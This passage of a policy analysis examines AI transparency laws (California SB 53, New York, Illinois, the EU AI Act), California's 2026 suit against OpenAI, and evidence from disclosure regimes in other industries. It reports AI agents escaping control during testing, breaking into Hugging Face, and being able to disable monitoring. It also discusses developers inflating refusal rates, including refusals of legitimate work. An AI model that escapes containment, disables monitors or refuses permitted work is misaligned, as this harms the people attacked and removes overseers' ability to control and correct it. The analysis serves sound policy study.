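The meaning of "discover" could matter even more. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a note for company lawyers, lists it among the terms the law leaves undefined. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May. If that team's knowledge counts as the company's and what it saw was reportable, the deadline would have fallen in mid-June, before the attack. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand what happened, a company with poor internal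 communication gets more time.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, California and New York were the first states to pass laws that impose transparency duties on frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds independent audits. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington research institute CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

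The EU AI Act covers more developers than California's law. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and stricter ones apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Companies that follow the code can show compliance more easily. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still meet the Act's requirements.

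| Law | Published | Sent to officials | Outside check | Documentation for downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report at release | Critical incidents; risk summaries on internal use | Developer states how far it used outside evaluators | Only the public documents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; report at release | Safety incidents | No audit required | Only the public documents |
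| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Independent audits from 2028 | Only the public documents |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; for systemic-risk models, safety reports and serious incidents | Outside evaluators for systemic-risk models under the code, with exceptions | Capabilities, limits and information for integrating the model |

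The last column matters most to the firm building an office assistant. In Europe, the model's developer must give that firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Under the code, the firm can also ask for more and should normally get an answer within 14 days. This duty should improve the early steps of the response chain, because someone responsible for the product is more likely to read a document addressed to them than to search a 200-page system card. The duty does not apply to open-source models without systemic risk. It is also unclear whether developers' documents include specific weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept unverifiable claims of authorization, or whether firms change their products after reading the documents.

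European officials would probably have been entitled to a report on an event like the Hugging Face breach. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, that would add $120 million to the expected cost of a breach in the earlier example, compared with $200,000 under SB 53. A regulator might never impose the maximum, but the company could not treat the possible fine as a minor expense.

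### What officials have done so far

California's Office of Emergency Services has apparently not published a count of the critical safety incidents that developers have reported to it, and its first annual report is not due until 2027. In the law's early months, Mondaq wrote that the office had not released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website.

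No fine under SB 53 is on record. The best-known complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the framework promised safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

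California does not appear to have acted on the complaint. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule written by the company it binds. SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so the attorney general could ask a court to decide what OpenAI's framework required. A ruling against OpenAI would make companies take their published promises more seriously, but it would also give them a reason to add more exceptions to the next version.

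The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. It sent information requests that month and received replies from more than 30 companies. It has not announced any fines under these duties. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

Georgetown University describes a more active use of disclosures, in which regulators would order extra tests or safeguards where needed and escalate serious failures into enforcement or a joint response with federal agencies. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and pass them on, and it lets the attorney general sue, but it does not let either order a company to run a test or add a safeguard.

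### California's case against OpenAI

California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over its safety practices on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

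SB 53 could still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another statute. But the older laws offer remedies that SB 53's section on fines does not. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

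OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably reduce risk more than the penalties would.

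The 80 cases also suggest that SB 53 was not giving the state complete information. The attorney general had to use subpoenas, and complains that OpenAI answered them with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company had not provided details of every incident it knew about. If the law had required a report on each loss of control, the state would have had a list to start from. International Business Times UK notes that the figure comes from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so some of the cases may have been minor.

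OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case may affect how candid developers are. The attorney general blames OpenAI for a lack of transparency, but also uses its published findings against it, including the October report about agents that could disable monitoring. A rival's lawyer could conclude that publishing less is safer, or that the partial answers to the subpoenas made things worse. California could encourage the second conclusion by seeking lower penalties from companies that report an incident promptly and in full, and higher ones from companies whose incidents come to light some other way.

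### The dispute over mandates

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest defense of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, but that waiting for proof leaves people exposed. It therefore proposes letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government would then check the companies' claims and use what it learns to write better rules.

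Several contributors to the report have since taken jobs with interested parties. One author joined Anthropic, another joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI. They worked on the report before they moved, and readers should judge their argument on its merits, but they should also know about these ties.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research institute, reaches a similar view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good argument against a law that names particular tests, since a test that was demanding in 2025 might be useless by 2027, but it is a weaker argument against emergency powers, which do not have to specify the technology in advance.

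Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes SB 53 because it gives the state no emergency powers to respond to the warnings it receives. A company that reported an out-of-control agent could decide for itself whether to shut it down. Companies usually have strong reasons to stop an attack, and OpenAI began stopping its tests before it told the public about them. Emergency powers would matter most when a company disagrees with officials about the danger or would lose a great deal by stopping.

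SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves out many near misses, which are far more common than catastrophes and teach some of the same lessons. The law should collect near misses if it is meant to produce evidence for later rules, as Ziosi and colleagues suggest. They recognize part of this problem, writing that California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, strengthen its system for evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

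Opponents argue that even the present duties cost too much. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, require complex, costly procedures and impose costs far beyond the state that outweigh the local benefits. Courts interpret the US Constitution as limiting such burdens on interstate trade, even when Congress has not legislated. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders.

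The firm has long argued that mandates burden startups and do little for users. The first objection has only limited force against SB 53, because startups that have not trained a model above 10²⁶ operations have no duties under it. Those that have, but earn less than $500 million, mostly have to publish basic facts, report serious incidents and avoid false statements. The objection would be stronger if states adopted conflicting rules, but for now the three state laws are similar. SB 53 also overrides new local rules on the subject and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard.

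The objection about users is stronger. People rarely read long documents about the products they use, and SB 53 does not require on-screen warnings or a document for downstream developers, so its benefits have to come mainly through officials, critics and the companies themselves. If officials do not act on what they receive, the law loses much of its justification, even if its cost is modest.

Another criticism, made in R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, is that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. The redaction rules address most of this concern, but companies can also use them to hide embarrassing results. An official could find out how often that happens by spot-checking the unredacted reports, but the law does not assign anyone that job.

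### California's proposals to go beyond disclosure

SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm. The break-ins of 2026 changed his position. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he told state agencies on September 18 to recommend outside evaluators for AI companies, a "kill switch", and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

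He also ordered agencies to speed up implementation of two new laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws help build an auditing profession but do not by themselves require every frontier developer to hire an auditor.

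Under recommendations released on November 18, California would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would no longer choose their own minimum standards. Auditors would turn the standards into tests and send the state their unredacted findings.

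California would license the auditors and could revoke a license if a firm lost its independence or expertise. The state might also assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A staff member at METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them. If the state assigned auditors, they would face less of that pressure, and companies could not shop for a favorable report.

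Several proposals would expand disclosure about AI development. They would make more kinds of incident reportable and shorten the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to report how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about a problem and have less to lose by reporting it.

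The shorter deadline would have helped only modestly in July, requiring Anthropic to tell the state about its break-ins by July 26, four days before it told the public. The wider definition would probably matter more, since officials would also hear about events that companies never make public. But staff with two days to report may not yet understand what happened, so the state would need to treat early reports as provisional and avoid punishing honest mistakes in them.

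The most far-reaching proposals would let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI and order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterward.

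An emergency shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know the agents were its own until more than a week after they broke in. Officials could have intervened earlier only if they had heard about the warning signs in May and understood them, so such a power depends on good monitoring and prompt reports. It would also do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

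None of these recommendations has legal force yet. They cover only catastrophic risk, leaving out harms such as discrimination and threats to children's mental health. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

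## Measured effects of disclosure in other industries

SB 53 and similar laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, and research on AI disclosure has mostly measured outcomes other than harm, such as downloads in the model card experiment. Other industries have had disclosure rules for decades, and researchers there have counted hospital admissions, identity thefts and injuries. Disclosure appears to have made some mines safer, and it may have modestly reduced identity theft, but it left some heart patients worse off. Restaurant hygiene grades may not have prevented any illness, although they are disclosure's most famous success.

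### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. From January 16, 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, or a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

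Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records and confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, they estimated that mandatory hygiene grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. The effect reached its full size by the second quarter of 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterward, customers spent 5.7% more than before at restaurants with an A, 0.7% more at those with a B, and about 1% less at those with a C.

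In cities in the county that were slow to make the cards mandatory, restaurants could choose whether to display them. There, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with lower grades did about as well. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card assumed the restaurant had not been inspected yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore leave its card down and be taken for one awaiting inspection, much as an AI developer can withhold a bad test result and be taken for one that never ran the test.

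Restaurants' hygiene scores rose after grades became public, but the increase probably overstates the improvement in hygiene. Unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were ignoring a violation or two to spare them a B. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, describes grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI developer that judges whether its own model has reached a capability threshold has a much stronger reason to be lenient than these inspectors, who had no financial stake in the restaurants.

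### Did the grades prevent illness?

Because the scores were open to doubt, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, they estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared, and officials and commentators often cited the hospital result in debates about them.

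*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data, and the result now looks much weaker. Just before restaurant grading began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and the main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Five counties warned the public about raw eggs, egg producers tightened their safety practices, and infections fell across the region. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, reported salmonella infections fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

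Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these hypothetical grades was a 24% fall in admissions, nearly the same as the 27% fall estimated for Los Angeles from the same data.

They also found a flaw in the model itself. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with other places, and compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. Using both comparisons gives a *triple difference*:

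*effect = (foodborne change in Los Angeles − foodborne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)*

Take "elsewhere" to be the rest of Southern California, and measure changes in logarithms, so that −0.19 is a fall of about 17%. The correct calculation is

*(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01*

This is practically zero. But Jin and Leslie's model assumed that both kinds of illness followed one shared trend outside Los Angeles. The average of a fall in one and a rise in the other was −0.05, so the model in effect calculated

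*(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29*

An effect of zero had become an apparent fall of about a quarter.

The flaw matters less if the comparison is with all of California, as in the original study. The corrected model still shows a fall of about 18% in that case. Adding campylobacter, a common infection that Jin and Leslie left out, reduces the fall to about 10%, which could be due to chance. The dispute therefore depends largely on which places make the better comparison.

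In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it would not easily explain why infections fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

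The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's estimate for mandatory cards is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 18%. In an earlier version of their paper, they explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so even a sound study could miss a substantial benefit. They did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue.

AI incidents can also share a cause, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests did. If a disclosure law had taken effect for Anthropic, Meta and Google in the month Irregular fixed its network, researchers comparing them with companies that used other testers could have wrongly credited the law with the improvement.

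### Data-breach notices and identity theft

All US states now require companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal information. These laws could help because people who receive a notice can protect their accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending one may spend more on security.

US states passed data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states using Federal Trade Commission data in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They estimated that a law reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

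An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2007, found a much smaller effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* put its estimate at about 2%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quoted a draft that found no statistically significant effect. The benefit may have grown as companies improved their security, which would make it partly a long-run effect. The earlier estimate may also have been too imprecise to detect the benefit.

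Romanosky and colleagues note that corporate breaches caused at most 30% of known identity thefts. If the disclosure laws affected only those thefts, the 6.1% reduction in identity theft means they prevented at least a fifth of them (6.1/30). That would be a large effect for a letter many people probably ignore, so either companies' own precautions caused much of the reduction or the estimate is too high. However, a notice may also prompt a victim to report a theft that would otherwise have gone uncounted, which would make the measured reduction smaller than the real one.

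*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of breach laws as "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that treating them all as one policy is a mistake. Some require companies to notify regulators as well as consumers, some let individuals sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. An average across states could hide the effect of a good law among several useless ones. The same could happen if researchers pooled California's confidential AI incident reports with a system that warned possible victims.

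### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Unlike the information that most disclosure laws reveal, these records were already public, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could study what happens when the same information is displayed more prominently and reaches different readers.

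A study of mine-safety disclosure compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. Citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%, according to Woody's commentary on the study, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. A conference summary by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues put both declines at about 11%. Workers also became less productive, which suggests that the mines gave up some output for safety.

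Investors appear to have noticed the records. An earlier version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39%, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion, when it disclosed an imminent danger order. Inspectors issue these orders for hazards that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Executives who expect such a drop in value have a reason to fix hazards sooner.

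Among the five cases, the mining case is the best evidence that disclosure itself reduced harm. Researchers could compare mines with and without the disclosure requirement, and inspectors wrote the citations, so owners could not lower the count by staying silent. The comparison is imperfect because companies registered with the SEC may have faced other pressures at the time that private owners did not.

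Few investors read system cards, which are public. Google and Meta already file financial reports, and a rule could require them to list serious AI incidents in those reports. But no government agency inspects AI developers and issues citations, so the companies would mostly be reporting their own opinion of their safety.

### Reported pollution and measured pollution

Since the late 1980s, US industrial plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the data in the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants later reported large falls in their emissions to the air, though the inventory depends heavily on companies' own figures. It is hard to say how much of the reported decline the inventory caused, because the requirement applied nationwide, leaving no similar exempt states for comparison, and the inventory has no figures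 from before it began.

Some of the reported improvement may not have happened. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors, which did not always show reductions as large as those the companies reported. A monitor may pick up pollution from several sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular plant lied, but it makes the reports weaker evidence of cleaner air.

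Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. About 30% of such numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. If the monitor readings follow the pattern and the companies' figures do not, someone may have guessed or invented the figures. But a plant that halved all its true figures before reporting them could still pass this test.

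Reporting can become more accurate over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) examines reports of lead pollution made under the same law. The EPA contacts plants about suspicious figures and compares their reports with other environmental data.

Serious errors still get into published data. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, used EPA data to find an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a reporter later found that it did not exist. The figures were on the agency's website for anyone to find, yet they had caused no public outcry, and no one had corrected them until a journalist investigated.

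AI developers' safety results are more like the inventory than like mine inspections. xAI, for example, chose the requests and the grading model for its published refusal rates. Like a pollution monitor, an outside tester could repeat the measurement at regular intervals, using its own requests.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Publishing accurate figures can do harm if people improve their figures in the wrong way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether the report cards led doctors and hospitals to turn away patients who were difficult to treat.

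Dranove and colleagues studied the effects of hospital report cards using national data on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Patients also became better matched with hospitals, but on balance health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest, and treatment used more resources.

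In a hypothetical example, a surgeon operates on 80 lower-risk patients, 1% of whom die, and 20 high-risk patients, 10% of whom die. Her overall death rate is 2.8%. If she refuses all the high-risk patients, her published rate falls to 1%, although her skill has not changed. If 15% of the refused patients then die under a weaker treatment, total deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8. A report card can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may see warning signs that the adjustment misses.

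Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion to the short run. Hospitals might eventually have responded by improving their care, which takes longer than turning patients away. Disclosure could therefore be harmful in the near term and have a better effect in the long run.

An AI developer judged on how many dangerous requests its model refuses could take a similar shortcut by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate work such as Hugging Face's analysis of the attack on its systems. Publishing the refusal rate for harmless requests alongside the rate for dangerous ones would make this easier to spot.

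| Disclosure | Who responded | Were the data verified? | How soon the effect came | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Restaurants, diners and inspectors | County inspectors gave the scores | Scores rose within six months; the fall in illness is disputed | Inspectors became lenient; an earlier outbreak distorted the results |
| Data-breach notices | Probably consumers and companies | Companies report their own breaches | About 2% less identity theft in data to 2007, 6.1% in data to 2009 | The estimates are unstable |
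| Mine-safety records | Mine owners and investors | Inspectors wrote the citations | The 11–13% falls are averages after the 2010 law | Productivity fell |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Industrial plants | EPA checks some of the plants' own figures | Reported falls came over several years | Monitors did not always confirm the falls |
| Heart surgery report cards | Surgeons, hospitals and patients | Deaths are hard to hide, but severity is open to judgment | Outcomes worsened in the short run | Hospitals avoided the sickest patients |

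### Conditions for success

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to help. It concluded that successful policies have to be accurate, stay ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and, above all, focus on the needs of ordinary citizens. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) gave the most importance to whether the information becomes part of how readers and companies routinely make decisions.

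Restaurant hygiene grades can reach diners as they decide where to eat, whether posted in a window or on a website. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to display hygiene scores online. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

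These conditions are sensible, but the evidence that meeting them reduces harm is weaker than it once seemed. Ho and colleagues point out that Fung and colleagues, who treated restaurant grading as a model for other policies, relied on the Los Angeles evidence alone. Simple, well-placed information can change what customers and businesses do, but the claim that it also prevents illness needs better support.

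AI disclosures only partly meet the conditions. All Los Angeles restaurants underwent the same inspection, while AI developers choose many of their own tests and report them under different headings. Common tests would remove that difference, but a single letter grade would probably tempt developers to aim for the cutoff, as restaurants and inspectors apparently did. Some warnings, such as Microsoft's catalog note on Grok 4, reach buyers at the right time.

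Diners can protect themselves by choosing another restaurant, and firms can choose another AI model, but the people a model harms are often not its customers. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by declining to buy from OpenAI. Pollution is similar, since residents may live beside a plant whose products they never buy. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* found that information rules often fail to change companies' environmental behavior and that rules backed by legal mechanisms show the most promise. AI disclosure probably also needs the backing of a court or regulator when the people harmed are not customers.

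Harm also has to be common enough to count. Fraud attempts and jailbreaks are frequent, but developers publish too little usage data for anyone to calculate rates. Verification is the condition met least well, because outsiders still cannot confirm most of what a system card reports.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He compares disclosures to fine print that people deride and click past, and argues that the method remains popular despite failing in many fields.

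*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) attributes part of the failure of disclosure laws to the politics behind them and the incentives of the companies that must comply. It focuses mainly on whether readers can use the information they receive. It also argues that mandates often harm the people they are supposed to protect, and the heart surgery study is a good example.

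Ho and colleagues cite research finding that nursing home ratings steered patients only slightly toward better homes, and that grades given to schools affected house prices less over time. Warning labels on a flattering chatbot also had only small effects.

The sceptical case is weaker when companies respond more than consumers do. Mine owners, for example, improved safety without any help from coal buyers. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* argues that researchers should judge a disclosure by its aim. A static disclosure is meant to help people choose among existing products, while a dynamic one is meant to make companies improve them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies well to a long system card for ordinary users, but less well to a warning for security teams or a figure that executives know investors will read.

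### The closest comparison, and rare catastrophes

Data-breach notices are the closest match to AI incident reports, though not to system cards. Several of the 2026 AI incidents were data breaches in the ordinary sense, and both kinds of report have readers who can use a warning to replace stolen passwords. Evidence of reduced harm is stronger for mine-safety disclosure, but copying it for AI would first require independent inspectors. If AI incident reports work about as well as breach notices, they may give possible victims a fairly small benefit that could take years to measure.

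None of these comparisons can establish whether disclosure prevents rare catastrophes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in harm at the 5% significance level, a researcher comparing equal periods before and after a law would need about 350 harmful events in the first period, assuming the events are independent. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, so roughly a year of data before the law and a year after might have been enough. For a catastrophe that happens once a decade, each period would have to last about 3,500 years.

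Real harms are often correlated, which makes the problem worse. Ho and colleagues mention a 2014 salmonella outbreak at one company that may have accounted for nearly 20% of California's foodborne hospital admissions that year. One AI catastrophe could likewise do more harm than all the smaller incidents of the previous decade combined, and a study that ended just before it would miss that harm.

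Reputation also works less well for rare events. A restaurant that keeps getting a C can lose customers and respond by cleaning its kitchen, and a surgeon's record builds up over many operations. An AI developer might go years without a catastrophe because its safeguards are good or because it has been lucky, and its customers could not tell which. After a large enough disaster, the threat of losing customers would come too late to prevent the harm, and the company might be unable to pay for the damage.

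Researchers can instead count warning signs, such as escapes from test environments or failures of monitoring. They would have to show that these events precede larger harms, because a developer could eliminate the common kind of escape and still be exposed to a rarer one. The equivalent in mining is the imminent danger order, which records a hazard before it kills anyone. But a government inspector issues that order, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether a near miss was serious.

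## How disclosure today could shape later rules and norms

Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure directly how disclosure affects them. But disclosure could still matter by changing the rules and habits that govern later models. A voluntary practice can become a legal duty, a published fact can persuade lawmakers to act, and companies may keep habits they formed early. California is a good place to test these possibilities because its lawmakers explained where their ideas came from.

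### From a promise to a statute

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered public reports on significant new models, outside testing and protection of unreleased model weights, but did not mention a safety framework.

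Companies developed safety frameworks themselves. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own before the end of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' frameworks and found that they shared many elements, including tests for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development.

The British and South Korean governments then helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, they announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish a framework by early 2025 if they had not already, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). California made publication compulsory for large developers when SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, 26 months after the White House commitments and 16 months after the Seoul summit.

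The table compares the three texts. The Seoul wording comes from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and the statute from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

| Practice | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each major new model | Promised | Reaffirmed | Required by the time of release |
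| Protection of unreleased model weights | Promised | Promised | Framework must describe it |
| Outside testing | Promised | Reaffirmed | Framework and release report must describe it |
| Published safety framework | – | Promised | Required of large developers |
| Thresholds for severe risk | – | Promised | Framework must describe them |
| Public reasons for changing the framework | – | Promised | Required within 30 days of a material change |
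| Holding back a model if safeguards fall short | – | Promised for extreme cases | – |
| Ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | Promised | Reaffirmed | Left to a separate California law |

Some exceptions in the Seoul commitments also carried over into SB 53. In Seoul, companies reserved the right to withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but agreed to share more with governments. SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds and requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

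California's SB 53 leaves out the strongest promise companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The law requires a company only to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. A company that makes the stronger promise in its own framework has to keep it, but can also remove it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

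### Did the voluntary frameworks cause the law?

Lawmakers said they were building on what companies already did. In SB 53, the Legislature found that the major developers had made published frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments and linked to the Seoul text.

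Some participants had expected the voluntary commitments to lead to regulation. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, the adviser to xAI, said the Seoul commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The White House text described its commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. These predictions make it harder to argue that lawmakers invented the connection afterward.

But California might well have passed some kind of law anyway. Wiener had already tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). The report noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering bills on published safety protocols. So the voluntary frameworks probably influenced what SB 53 required more than whether California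 acted.

Voluntary commitments become law less reliably than the safety framework alone would suggest. The White House commitments also included rewards for people who report flaws and more research on bias, and SB 53 requires neither. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, though Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

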